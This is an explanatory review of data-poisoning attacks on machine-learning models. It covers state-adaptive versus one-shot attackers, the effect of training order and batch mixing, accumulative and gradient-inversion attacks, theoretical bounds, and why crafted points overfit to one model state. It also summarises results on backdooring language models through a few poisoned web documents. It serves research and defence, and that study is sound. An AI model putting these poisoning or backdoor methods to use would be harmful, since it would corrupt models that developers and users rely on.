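# Adaptive data poisoning and its robustness to training order and mixing

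## Poisoned data, training order and what "adaptive" means

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves in a way its developer did not want. Each such example is a *poisoned point*, and the share of poisoned points among all training examples is the *poisoning rate*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and lists an attack on spam filters two years later. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the cases outside the laboratory. Tay was built to learn language from its users, and it learned offensive statements.

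Although a training set is unordered, a model trains on it in small batches, one after another, and each batch changes the model slightly. The effect of a poisoned point therefore depends on the state of the model when the point is used and on the genuine examples in the same batch. An attacker who can choose when a point is used has a very different task from one who can only add points to the dataset beforehand, and we may learn little about the second attacker from a result about the first.

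### How a model meets its data

A neural network turns an input into an output with the help of a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The values of all the parameters at one moment of training make up the *model state*, θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model in state θ does on the example z, and training is a search for a state with low loss over the training set. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. The learner starts from a random state θ₀, draws a small *batch* of b examples, computes the average gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves the parameters a short way against it:

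θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

The sum runs over the b examples z in the batch at step t. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter grows, so the minus sign moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate* η scales the size of the step. Developers often lower it during training, so the same gradient moves the model less late in a run than early.

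An *epoch* is one full pass through the training set. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier for 40 epochs before attacking it. With batches of 100, this took 500 steps per epoch, or 20,000 in total. The learner normally *shuffles* the examples into a new random order before each epoch, so that every batch is roughly a random sample of the whole set.

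The gradient in the formula depends on θₜ, so the same example pushes the parameters in different directions at different moments, and a poisoned point crafted for one model state can lose its effect at another (*state overfitting*). The formula also averages gradients over the batch, so a single poisoned point in a batch of 100 contributes only one of the 100 gradients being averaged. This combination of poisoned and genuine examples, in the training set and in each batch, is called *mixing*. Shuffling makes the mix uneven across batches. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, a batch of 100 holds one poisoned point on average, but more than a third of the batches hold none.

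### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker may use

Researchers usually sort poisoning by its goal, and Cinà and colleagues illustrate the three main goals with a classifier for street signs. In an *availability attack*, which they call indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model perform badly in general. The poisoned points tilt the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit" until the classifier misreads ordinary stop signs. In a *targeted attack*, the boundary hardly moves, except for a small dent around one chosen stop sign, which the model now reads as a speed limit. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the trigger is a sticker, the classifier reads clean signs correctly but misreads any stop sign that carries the sticker.

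Attacks with these goals differ in how easily a developer notices them. NIST points out that an availability attack usually shows up in standard performance measures because it damages them so much. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal a targeted attack or a backdoor in this way. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on targeted poisoning of image classifiers, describes a trade-off between these two. Someone who plants a backdoor must be able to alter the input at the time of use to insert the trigger, but doesn't need to know in advance which images will be used. A targeted attacker doesn't alter the final input but must choose it before training.

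The *feasible set* is the collection of inputs and labels the attacker is allowed to use. In the experiments in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), every input coordinate must lie between −1 and 1, which prevents the attacker from shifting the model with one enormous outlier. Attacks on image classifiers often work under a tighter *clean-label* condition, which requires the label to stay correct and the picture to look normal. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) allows each pixel value to shift by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, plus a small change of colour. The feasible set limits what an attack can do, because the attacker can push the model in a given direction only if some permitted example has a gradient that points that way.

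### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker and the learner each solve an optimisation problem, and the learner's sits inside the attacker's. Write D for the genuine data, P for the poisoned points, F for the feasible set, L for the total training loss and A for the attacker's objective, a number that is high when the attack has worked. Then the attacker's problem is:

maximise A(θ̂(P)) over all P in F, where θ̂(P) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P; θ)

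The learner, on the right, minimises its loss as usual on genuine and poisoned examples together, without distinguishing between them. The attacker, on the left, can influence θ only by changing the examples the learner trains on. The *attack strength* is the change in A caused by a given number of poisoned points.

Only A depends on the goal. For an availability attack, A is the model's loss on held-out genuine examples. For a targeted attack, it measures how firmly the model assigns the attacker's label to the chosen input. Cinà and colleagues add a term that rewards good performance on everything else, so that the model stays accurate for legitimate users. For a backdoor attack, A has the same form, except that the inputs the attacker wants misread contain the trigger.

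This problem is hard to solve because the attacker can judge a candidate P only by finding out what training on it would produce. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the basic procedure as a loop in which the attacker trains the model on the poisoned set until it settles in a local minimum, uses the trained model to improve the poisoned points, and trains again. Researchers managed this for small models such as support vector machines (a classical type of classifier) in the early 2010s. For deep networks, Huang and colleagues consider the full problem intractable, and most published attacks on such networks approximate it.

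The formula also leaves something out, and for the question of order the omission is serious. It speaks of "the θ that minimises" the loss as though there were one, and as though the learner always reached it. Where the loss has a single minimum and training runs until it gets there, that is harmless, since the order of the examples affects the route and not the destination. A deep network has a great many minima. Which of them it ends up near depends on the random starting state θ₀ and on the order π in which the batches arrive. Huang and colleagues say plainly that chance determines both and that the attacker knows neither. A more honest version of the problem replaces the minimiser with the actual training run:

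maximise the average of A(train(D ∪ P; θ₀, π)) over all P in F, the average being over random θ₀ and π

Here train(…) stands for the model state at the end of a run with that start and that order. Huang and colleagues describe the attacker's objective as an expected value over starting states and the paths gradient descent may take. An attacker who cannot control the run needs to do well on this average, and a set of points that solves the problem perfectly for one run may do poorly on it. The attacker cannot compute the average exactly and has to estimate it with *surrogate models*, which the attacker trains as stand-ins for the victim's.

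Even when the loss has a single minimum, order still matters if the learner sees each example only once. Wang and Chaudhuri studied this case, using a simple linear classifier that takes one gradient step per example as the data stream in. Its final state depends on the whole sequence of updates and does not minimise any objective the attacker can conveniently write down. A change to one example alters every later state, so some positions in the stream are more useful to an attacker than others.

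### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on poisoning use "adaptive" to mean at least three different things, and readers can easily misapply a conclusion about one to another.

**Adapting to the model state.** *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) considers a learner that updates on each item as it arrives. The attacker sees the current model and the incoming item, replaces the item with a poisoned one, which incurs a penalty, and observes the effect on the model before choosing its next action. It knows the update rule but not the future data. Questions of training order depend on this sense of "adaptive". A *state-adaptive attacker* sees the current model state and crafts new points in response during training, whereas a *one-shot attacker* must fix all the poisoned points before training starts.

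**Adapting to the drawn dataset.** In statistics and learning theory, an adaptive adversary looks at the sample before corrupting it. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024), the adaptive adversary inspects n drawn data points and replaces up to a fixed fraction of them. With 10,000 points and a fraction of 1 percent, it can replace any 100 points after reading all 10,000. The *oblivious* adversary must act before the points are drawn, by slightly altering the distribution they will come from. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same contrast as two games that differ only in whether the adversary submits the poisoned points before or after the dataset is drawn. The oblivious adversary in that paper still knows the learning algorithm and the full distribution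 of the data, but not which points will be drawn.

In both games the adversary finishes before training begins. An adversary who is adaptive in this statistical sense may therefore be a one-shot attacker in the sense used above, and never see a model state. The distinction between the two games' adversaries still matters for theory, because proofs about the value of keeping a dataset secret, or of training on a random part of it, compare the two. These proofs do not automatically cover an attacker who watches θ change.

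**Adapting to a known defence.** This is the ordinary meaning of "adaptive" in computer security. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also uses the word for an adversary who adapts to what the defender has done. Both papers are mainly about altered inputs to finished models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) still uses the term this way, for attacks that hide instructions in text a language model reads. A poisoner can also be adaptive in this sense, for instance by designing points to pass a filter whose rules are public, even if all the points must be submitted before training.

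Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker is adaptive in two of the three senses. It adapts to the dataset and to the defence, because it knows the whole data stream in advance, including its order, along with the training algorithm and any defence. It does not need to react to the model during training, because it can calculate every future state beforehand. Zhang and colleagues call such attackers clairvoyant and place them between the offline and the online case. A state-adaptive attacker is strong because it knows what state the model will be in when a given point acts on it. An attacker can learn this by watching the model or by calculating it from a fixed, known order, but random shuffling rules out the second method.

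### The two attackers side by side

| | State-adaptive attacker | One-shot attacker |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | The current model state and the data so far | At most the genuine data and some surrogate models, never the victim's model states |
| When the attacker acts | Again and again, during training | Once, before training starts |
| Who sets the order | The data stream; each poisoned point enters at the step for which the attacker made it | The learner, by random shuffling |
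| Everyday setting | A service that updates on user feedback | A scraped dataset that the developer shuffles |

The standard example for the left-hand column is an online shop that updates its recommendations based on what customers click. Zhang and colleagues mention e-commerce, where data from users arrive in sequence and are easy to manipulate on the way. But the assumption that the attacker sees θ is strong, since an ordinary customer sees recommendations and not parameters. It fits better in *federated learning*, where a server sends the current model to many devices and collects updates from them. Pang and colleagues point out that this gives a participant direct access to the parameters.

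Poisoning rates also mean different things in the two columns. Pang and colleagues work through a case in which the attacker controls every example for two epochs, after 40 clean epochs. Those examples are about 4.8 percent of all the examples fed to the model, and they arrive in one unbroken stretch. Shuffling would spread the same share over the entire run, so the percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

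A one-shot attacker typically works through the open web. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who posts altered images online and waits for a dataset scraper to collect them. Language models have made this route more pressing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how an adversary might place text on other people's web pages, and follows that text through crawling and data preparation, any stage of which may remove it. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an outsider can reach the data for pretraining, the first and broadest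 stage of training, but poisoning later stages requires access that people who only publish on the web do not have.

The 250-document result shows that a small, fixed set of backdoor documents can remain effective after a great deal of mixing. It does not show whether a point tuned to one particular model state would too. That question can arise even for the shop, if it stores its customers' feedback and trains on it a week later in random order. An attacker who had crafted each point for the current model would then unknowingly have become a one-shot attacker, with points made for states the model may never be in again.

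## What an attacker can do who sees the model at every step

An attacker who tailors each poisoned point to the model's current state has the best possible conditions when the model trains on that point before its state changes. Experiments show roughly how much damage poisoning can do under these conditions.

### The greedy step

In an availability attack, the attacker wants a high loss on a set V of held-out genuine examples. Write g_V for the gradient of that loss at the current state θₜ, and g_B for the average gradient of the batch the model trains on next. The update moves the parameters by −η·g_B. For a small step, the change in the loss on V is roughly its slope times the distance moved:

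L(V; θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(V; θₜ) − η · (g_V · g_B)

The dot between the two gradients is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. It equals the length of g_V times the length of g_B times the cosine of the angle between them. The approximation drops terms of order η², which come from the curvature of the loss, so it is less reliable for larger steps.

Normal training lowers the loss on V because the gradient of a genuine batch points roughly the same way as g_V, which makes their inner product positive. An attacker wants a negative inner product, and the *greedy* attack, as Pang and colleagues formulate it, picks the permitted batch with the lowest inner product at each step. To make the inner product strongly negative, the attacker needs a long gradient with high gradient alignment to the reverse of g_V. For a targeted attack, the same formula holds with the chosen input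 and the attacker's label in place of V, but the attacker wants the loss to fall. In both cases, the attacker needs the current model state to evaluate the two gradients at θₜ.

Mixing enters through g_B. If a share α of the batch is poisoned, g_B is (1 − α) times the average genuine gradient g_C plus α times the average poisoned gradient g_P. The step raises the loss on V only if

−(g_V · g_P) > ((1 − α)/α) · (g_V · g_C)

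With one poisoned point in a batch of 100, the poisoned gradient's component against g_V has to be 99 times as large as the average genuine gradient's component along it. With ten poisoned points, their average gradient's component against g_V has to be nine times as large. This can be feasible in a well-trained model, because the genuine gradients largely cancel and their average is short, while a single badly fitting example can still have a long gradient.

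Pang and colleagues measured the effect of one greedy step on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network, a ResNet-18, had reached 83.38 percent accuracy, and training on another batch of 100 genuine images raised it to 84.07 percent. When the attacker could instead alter all 100 images by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, accuracy fell to 82.11 percent. Doubling the permitted change lowered it to 80.85 percent. So even with control of the whole batch and knowledge of the exact model state, an attacker who has to keep the images looking normal lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points per step.

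### Whether it pays to look ahead

A greedy attacker considers only the next update. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker tries to minimize the discounted sum of future penalties for altering data and for the model's distance from the attacker's goal. Since the future data are unknown, the attacker estimates their distribution from the items seen so far, plans several alterations ahead on a simulated stream, carries out only the first, and then plans again. Zhang and colleagues found that a greedy rule did poorly by comparison.

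They also bounded what the attacker loses by not knowing the true data distribution. If the estimate differs from the truth by ε, the extra cost is at most γ·C·ε/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest possible cost of one step and the discount factor γ, a number below one, sets how much future costs count. The bound is proportional to ε, so the attacker can lower it by observing more data and improving the estimate. But the bound is loose when γ is close to one. At γ = 0.99, it equals 9,900·C·ε.

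Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, judged greedy attacks more favorably. Their attacker changes only the labels, moving each one part of the way from its true value to the attacker's preferred value. The attacker looks only one step ahead, but first simulates the whole process to find out how much weight to give that next step. Greedy attacks calibrated this way came close to those of an attacker who knew the entire future data stream. The two papers are compatible if the calibration explains this success, since it makes a one-step rule account for long-run effects.

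For a linear model Margiotta and colleagues could solve for where the average learner ends up. Let d be 0 when the learner has learned the true rule and 1 when it has learned the attacker's. With a batch of P examples and a cost c for altering labels,

d = 1 / (c · P/(P + 2) + 1)

At c = 1 this gives 0.75 for batches of one example, 0.55 for batches of ten, and 0.5 in the limit of very large batches. The attacker can fit the alteration to the particular examples in a small batch, but in a large one the same setting has to work for all the labels. When the attacker's rule is the exact reverse of the true one, a value of 0.5 leaves the learner halfway between the two, and if altering the data becomes slightly easier, the learner starts giving mostly wrong answers. Margiotta and colleagues also saw such a sudden collapse in a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

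### Exploiting a known order

Wang and Chaudhuri consider an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance, and they distinguish two goals. In the *semi-online* setting, only the final classifier matters, as when a company trains on a stream once and then deploys the result. The attacker maximises A(θ_T), where T is the length of the stream. In the *fully online* setting, people use the classifier while it is still learning, for instance to predict prices, and the attacker maximises the sum of A(θₜ) over all steps.

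In either setting, the attacker needs to know how changing the example at position i affects the objective. By the chain rule, this effect is a product with one factor for every later update. Wang and Chaudhuri compute all these products in one backward pass through the stream, then adjust the examples to increase the objective, returning them to the feasible set after each adjustment.

There remains the choice of which positions to alter, and they tried three ways of making it:

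- The Incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the largest effect.
- The Interval attack alters one unbroken run of examples and searches for the best place to put it.
- Teach-and-Reinforce spends part of the budget at the start of the stream and spreads the rest evenly over what follows.

The learner was a linear classifier already trained on separate clean data. It then received a stream of 400 examples from one of four datasets: artificial two-dimensional points, handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, and emails labelled spam or non-spam. Wang and Chaudhuri used two baselines for comparison. The first ignores order, building poisoned points with an older method for fixed datasets and inserting them at random positions. The second flips labels at the start, at the end or at random, and they reported whichever of these worked best.

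The best order-aware attack beat both baselines, by a clear margin on every dataset except the artificial one. Incremental and Interval did best in the semi-online setting, and Teach-and-Reinforce did best in the fully online one. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the semi-online attacks mostly changed examples near the end of the stream, where few later updates could weaken their effect. When it fell fast, they changed examples near the start, because only the early updates were large enough to matter. The fast-falling schedule was also the most vulnerable of those tested. In the fully online setting, the attacks favoured early positions under every schedule, since an early change affects nearly all the classifiers that are evaluated. On the image datasets, they sometimes spread out more.

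It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from knowing the order, because the order-blind baseline also differs from the other attacks in assuming that the learner minimises its loss over the whole dataset, which this learner doesn't do. A cleaner test would shuffle the order of the order-aware attack's own points.

### Preparing the model for a later batch

When an attacker repeats greedy steps, accuracy falls gradually, so anyone monitoring it can stop the training. Pang and colleagues looked for a way to keep accuracy steady and then make it drop in one update.

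Their idea follows from the greedy formula, in which a batch B at state θ does harm −η·s(θ). Here s(θ) is the inner product g_V · g_B at that state. A greedy attacker takes θ as given and changes B, but an attacker can also influence θ by poisoning earlier batches. So the attacker first runs an *accumulative phase*, a series of poisoned batches that move the model to a state where s is strongly negative. Pang and colleagues call the batch that then does the damage the trigger batch. This is unrelated to a backdoor trigger.

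Each batch in the accumulative phase has two jobs. It must keep the model accurate, so its gradient should resemble that of a genuine batch. It must also lower s, and since training moves the parameters against the gradient, the batch's gradient should point in the direction in which s rises. The attacker therefore adds the two directions,

(gradient of the genuine batch) + λ · (gradient of s with respect to θ)

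and alters the images until their own gradient has as large an inner product as possible with this sum. The number λ sets how much accuracy the attacker will risk for how much sensitivity. Computing the gradient of s takes second derivatives, but these turned out to be cheap: 2.47 seconds per batch, against 2.33 for the greedy attack.

Pang and colleagues tested two attacks on the same network, which started at 83.38 percent accuracy. In the first, one ordinary poisoned batch lowered accuracy to 72.07 percent. In the second, 1,000 steps of the accumulative phase lowered it only to 82.09 percent, but a single step on the trigger batch then cut it to 27.66 percent. The trigger batch contained only genuine data.

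These figures come from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker sends altered gradients to the server instead of altering images. The length of these gradients is limited to 10, which explains much of the gap between the two attacks. Without the limit, an attacker who scaled up the loss on an ordinary poisoned batch by a factor of 50 reduced the network's accuracy to 10.18 percent in one step, which is guessing level for ten classes. The accumulative phase works with shorter gradients, so a moderate limit hampers it less. When the limit was a hundred times stricter, the accumulative attack mostly failed too, and accuracy after the trigger batch was 80.98 percent at the same setting. Such a strict limit also slows down honest training.

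The effect was much smaller when the attacker could act only by altering images. After an accumulative phase, the step on the trigger batch lowered accuracy by between about 3 and 12 percentage points, depending on how much the attacker could alter the pixels and whether the trigger batch was also poisoned. Several of the larger drops also relied on raising the learner's momentum (how much of each update carries over into the next) from 0.9 to 1.1, which someone who only supplies data can't normally do. Without that change, the largest drop was 11 points, at a permitted pixel shift of about 25 out of 255. Mixing in clean data weakened the attack further. In one series, the trigger step lowered accuracy from 81.64 to 74.94 percent when the attacker could poison every example, but only from 81.43 to 79.28 percent when the attacker could poison 10 percent of them.

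All of this depends on a fixed sequence of batches. The trigger batch is harmful only at the model state the earlier batches have prepared; at the original state, the clean trigger batch raised accuracy by 0.69 points. Each accumulative batch is likewise made for the state left by the batches before it. Because s involves the gradient of the trigger batch, the attacker must know during the accumulative phase which examples the trigger batch will contain. If a developer stored the whole sequence and shuffled it, the 100 images of the trigger batch would scatter over about 90 of the 500 batches in an epoch. Most would be the only trigger image in their batch, and would reach the model at states that had not been prepared for them.

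The attack's dependence on the model's current state can also make it detectable. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) compares the current model's outputs on a new batch with those of a version from several epochs earlier. Poisoned and genuine batches differ on this measure, and the difference becomes clearer when the comparison uses an older version.

### Data that reproduce a chosen gradient

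In federated learning, an attacker who can send any gradient can wreck a model, while one who can only supply data is limited to the gradients of permitted examples. Earlier work had shown the two kinds of attack to be equivalent for models with a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, asked whether data could do the same harm to neural networks. They suspected that data poisoning had looked weak partly because poisoners usually get one attempt while gradient attackers may act at every step, so they gave both the same access.

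Their attacker knows the model state, the update rule and how the learner combines gradients, but cannot see the genuine examples in the current batch, so it uses a separate set of images from the same source instead. At every step, the attacker chooses a malicious gradient, then searches for images and labels that produce it at the current state. They took this search method, *gradient inversion*, from privacy research, where an eavesdropper reconstructs someone's training images from the gradients those images produced. The eavesdropper knows that a solution exists because the gradient came from real images, but a gradient chosen by a poisoner may not match any image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers and the network in the main experiment had 1.6 million parameters, so most gradients correspond to no image, and the attacker has to use the closest match.

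Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. Gradient Ascent reverses the batch's average gradient, so that training increases the loss. Orthogonal Gradient uses a gradient at a right angle to the genuine one, which should make training stall. Little Is Enough, an attack from research on distributed learning, starts from the average genuine gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's normal spread across examples. The attacker picks the multiple that most changes the combined result. This attack is meant to be hard to detect because genuine gradients already vary a good deal.

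The main experiments trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, with four runs per setting. At each step the attacker added poisoned images, which made up 1 to 48 percent of the batch. The learner used either plain stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a variant that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

When the attacker could send gradients directly, all three attacks reduced the network's accuracy to about 10 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, under both update rules. When the attacker had to send images, under plain gradient descent at the same rate, Gradient Ascent and Orthogonal Gradient at most slowed training slightly, but Little Is Enough made three of the four runs diverge using only valid images. "Valid" is a weak condition here, requiring only legal pixel values and an existing label, and the attack lost strength as Bouaziz and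 colleagues tightened it. Four runs is also a small sample. Still, the result is an availability attack on a neural network using only data, which Bouaziz and colleagues believe nobody had achieved before.

Under Adam, poisoned images never made the same network collapse. They only delayed and lowered its peak validation accuracy. Without an attack, it peaked at 67.1 percent in epoch 4. With 10 percent poisoned images made for Gradient Ascent, it peaked at 63.6 percent in epoch 19, and with 20 percent, at 61.2 percent in epoch 34. At 1 percent, the peak came an epoch or two later and was less than one percentage point lower. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute this to Adam's rescaling, which they say prevents abrupt divergence. That can't be the whole explanation, because gradients sent directly did break the network under Adam. Rescaling seems to protect the learner only when the attacker is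 limited to gradients that images can produce. The protection doesn't hold for every architecture either. A small vision transformer trained with Adam collapsed under two of the attacks, though only at higher poisoning rates.

They also tested Multi-Krum, a filter that measures how far each gradient in the batch lies from its nearest neighbours, discards the most isolated ones and averages the rest. They set it to withstand up to 10 percent of gradients being malicious. The table gives the share of poisoned images that passed the filter.

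| Poisoning rate | Gradient Ascent | Orthogonal Gradient | Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 18% | 97% |
| 20% | 91% | 85% | 87% |

At 20 percent, the filter is beyond its design limit and lets nearly everything through. Below that limit, it stops the two cruder attacks but almost entirely misses the one built to look normal. Attacks that pass the filter don't necessarily do damage. Little Is Enough sharply reduced accuracy at a rate of 5 percent, but overall Multi-Krum made the network more robust, though slightly less accurate.

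Bouaziz and colleagues call their set-up "an impractical threat model for now". The attacker needs the victim's parameters at every step, a supply of images from the same source, a loose definition of what counts as a valid image, and the right to insert new points into every batch. They suggest relaxing each of these requirements in later work, for example by using a surrogate model's parameters instead of the victim's. Their search for images was also too slow for them to try larger models.

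### Ceilings on the damage

Experiments show what particular attacks achieve, but a cleverer attack might always do better. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) compute an upper bound on what any state-adaptive attacker can achieve. In their model, the learner receives one point at a time. With a fixed probability, that point comes from the attacker, who has seen the entire history of training and may choose any point in the feasible set.

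Let h be any function that assigns a number to each model state, and let A(θ) be the attacker's objective at state θ. Let c be the largest possible sum of A(θ) and the expected change in h over the next update, across all states and permitted poisoned points. At each step, A(θₜ) is then on average at most c minus the expected change in h. Over a long run, the changes in h cancel except for the first and last values, so the long-run average of A cannot exceed c. Any h gives a valid upper bound, but the hard part is finding one that gives a low bound. Bose and colleagues found such functions for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They leave other learning algorithms, including deep networks, to future work.

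In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) worked out when a defender can guarantee anything about a model that learns tasks one after another. Their attacker knows the model's current state and uses it to find the features the model is most sensitive to. Their defender limits how far each new task can move the parameters. If the attacker can poison a constant fraction of all tasks and shift the data systematically, then in some cases no defence of this kind can guarantee that the model converges, because the poisoned tasks look like genuine changes in the data. The same is true without a systematic shift if the size of the poisoning is unbounded. Guarantees are possible when the attacker can poison only a limited number of tasks, or can add only bounded noise that averages to zero.

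Some guarantees against state-adaptive attackers assume a fixed data order. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers attackers who know the parameters at every iteration and revise their aims as the model changes. In its threat model, each poisoned example replaces a genuine one and occupies that example's place in the batches throughout training.

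## Why a point crafted for one model state can fail at another

When the learner shuffles its data, the model trains on each of a one-shot attacker's points once per epoch, each time in a state the attacker could not foresee. A point shows *state overfitting* if it moves the model toward the attacker's goal in the state the attacker crafted it for, but has little effect, or the opposite effect, in the states where the model actually trains on it.

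Several other failures look the same from outside, because they also end with a model that doesn't do what the attacker wanted.

State overfitting occurs when an attacker fits poisoned examples to one set of model parameters and those examples then work poorly on new parameters. This reverses the roles in ordinary overfitting, where a learner fits parameters to a limited set of examples and the model then does badly on new ones. To test for state overfitting, an experimenter keeps the poisoned points fixed and changes the model.

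*Failure to transfer between architectures* arises when the surrogate model and the victim have different structures. State overfitting can occur even between two copies of one network with different random starts, or between epoch 5 and epoch 30 of a single run. A comparison in *Witches' Brew* separates the two problems fairly well. Images crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45 percent of trials against newly trained ResNet-18s, but in only 8 percent against VGG11, an older design. Crafting on four ResNet-18s raised the success rate against ResNet-18 to 55 percent, but the rate against VGG11 was still only 7 percent. Success against VGG11 rose to 35 percent only when the attacker included VGG11 models among the surrogates.

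*Forgetting* means that the point worked when the model trained on it, but later training undid the change. It depends on what the model sees after the point, whereas state overfitting depends on what the model saw before. An experimenter can't distinguish the two from success rates at the end of training, and would have to record the attacker's objective just before and just after each step on a poisoned point.

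### A point that reverses its effect

Two weights are enough to show how this happens. Take a linear model that outputs w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ on the input (x₁, x₂), with half the squared error as its loss. The attacker wants the output 1 on the input (1, 0), where the model's output is simply w₁. The feasible set contains only points (a, a) with the label 1, where a lies between 0 and 2. One gradient step on such a point changes the target output by

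η · a · (1 − a·(w₁ + w₂))

The part in brackets is the label minus the model's current output on (a, a).

At weights (0, 0) that difference is 1, so the change is η·a and the attacker's best choice is a = 2, which raises the target output by 2η. At weights (0, 1) the model still outputs 0 on (1, 0), so the attacker's task looks the same. But the model now outputs 2 on the poisoned input (2, 2), which is above the label, so the step lowers both weights and the target output falls by 2η. The best choice at (0, 1) is a = ½, which raises the target output by only η/4.

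Genuine data can easily cause such a shift. A genuine example with input (0, 1) and label 1 pulls w₂ towards 1 without changing w₁. If w₁ is still near 0 when w₂ passes ½, the poisoned point (2, 2) starts to push the target output away from the attacker's goal. Better timing doesn't help if the model trains on both examples until it fits them perfectly. It then ends at w₂ = 1 and w₁ = −½, so the poisoned point has permanently pushed the target output the wrong way.

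The attacker crafted the point at (0, 0), where the benefit grows in proportion to a, and so chose a = 2. The harmful term, −η·a²·(w₁ + w₂), grows with the square of a but is zero at (0, 0). Crafting at a single state therefore favours the strongest point without showing that point's effect at other states.

### The two curvature terms

The same calculation works for any model with a smooth loss. Write g_T(θ) for the gradient of the loss on the chosen input with the attacker's label, and g_P(θ) for the gradient of the poisoned point. A small step on the poisoned point alone lowers the target loss by about η·u(θ), where

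u(θ) = g_T(θ) · g_P(θ)

Now let the model meet the point at a shifted state θ + δ. Both gradients will have changed. The matrix of second derivatives of each loss, its *Hessian*, describes how fast. With H_P for the poisoned point's Hessian and H_T for the target's, all taken at θ,

u(θ + δ) ≈ g_T · g_P + g_T · (H_P δ) + g_P · (H_T δ)

The attacker measured the product g_T · g_P while crafting. The term with H_P comes from the change in the poisoned point's gradient, and the term with H_T comes from the change in the gradient the attacker wants to imitate. In the example with a = 2, g_T is (−1, 0) and g_P is (−2, −2), so their product gives an effect of 2. The shift δ = (0, 1) makes the H_P term −4. The H_T term is zero because the target output doesn't depend on w₂. The total is −2, which matches the reversal found above.

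The H_T term matters when the shift changes the target output. If training has already raised w₁ from 0 to 0.1, this term lowers the effect by 0.2. This drop is not a failure, because the model is already closer to the attacker's goal.

The expansion also gives a rough idea of how far the model can move before the effect changes sign. Let cos φ be the gradient alignment at θ, and let λ_P and λ_T be the largest curvatures of the two losses in any direction. Neither curvature term can then outweigh the original effect, even jointly, as long as

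|δ| < cos φ / (λ_P/|g_P| + λ_T/|g_T|)

Better alignment widens this safe range and sharper curvature narrows it. In the example, the formula gives a limit of about 0.18, while the actual reversal along the w₂ axis occurs at 0.5. The formula's limit is lower because it holds for every direction, including the least favourable.

This analysis holds only for small shifts in the parameters. Two deep networks that started from different random parameters can be far apart, and the terms the expansion drops may then be larger than those it keeps. Whether a point crafted for one network still works on the other has to be tested experimentally.

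### Retraining the victim

Huang and colleagues reported the effect in 2020 while looking for a targeted attack on image classifiers trained from scratch. Points crafted on a single surrogate network overfitted to its weights at one epoch and failed to steer newly initialised networks. The success rate rose as they added surrogates, each at a different epoch, and levelled off at about 24 surrogates.

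Adding surrogates supplies both new random starts and new stages of training, so we can't tell from this result which of the two matters. Huang and colleagues also tested the starts separately. Their attack succeeded in 51 percent of victims when they kept the surrogates' original starting states throughout crafting, and in 60 percent when they kept drawing new ones. They call this difference modest but significant, but with about 100 training runs, chance alone could produce a nine-point gap. The surrogates with fixed starts were also already a varied group.

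Even poisoned points that transfer on average fail on some victim models. Huang and colleagues crafted six sets of 500 poisoned dog pictures, all aimed at the same photograph of a bird, and trained 300 victims on each set. Within each set, roughly half the victims misclassified the bird. The spread of results was almost identical across the six sets, so it came from the victims' random initializations and batch orders, not from luck in the crafting. Retraining only one victim would therefore have revealed very little about how well a set worked. The poisoning rate also matters. In another test, with 72 victims at each rate, the attack worked on some victims and failed on others at 0.5 percent, but worked on nearly all of them at 5 percent.

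Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, worked mainly with convex losses, for which they could prove that their poisoning points lead the learner to a model the attacker chose. Repeated runs with these losses mostly produced exactly the same number of errors. They also attacked a three-layer neural network that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, trying to make it read 1s as 7s, and found the poisoning highly sensitive to the batch size, the starting weights and even the order of the batches.

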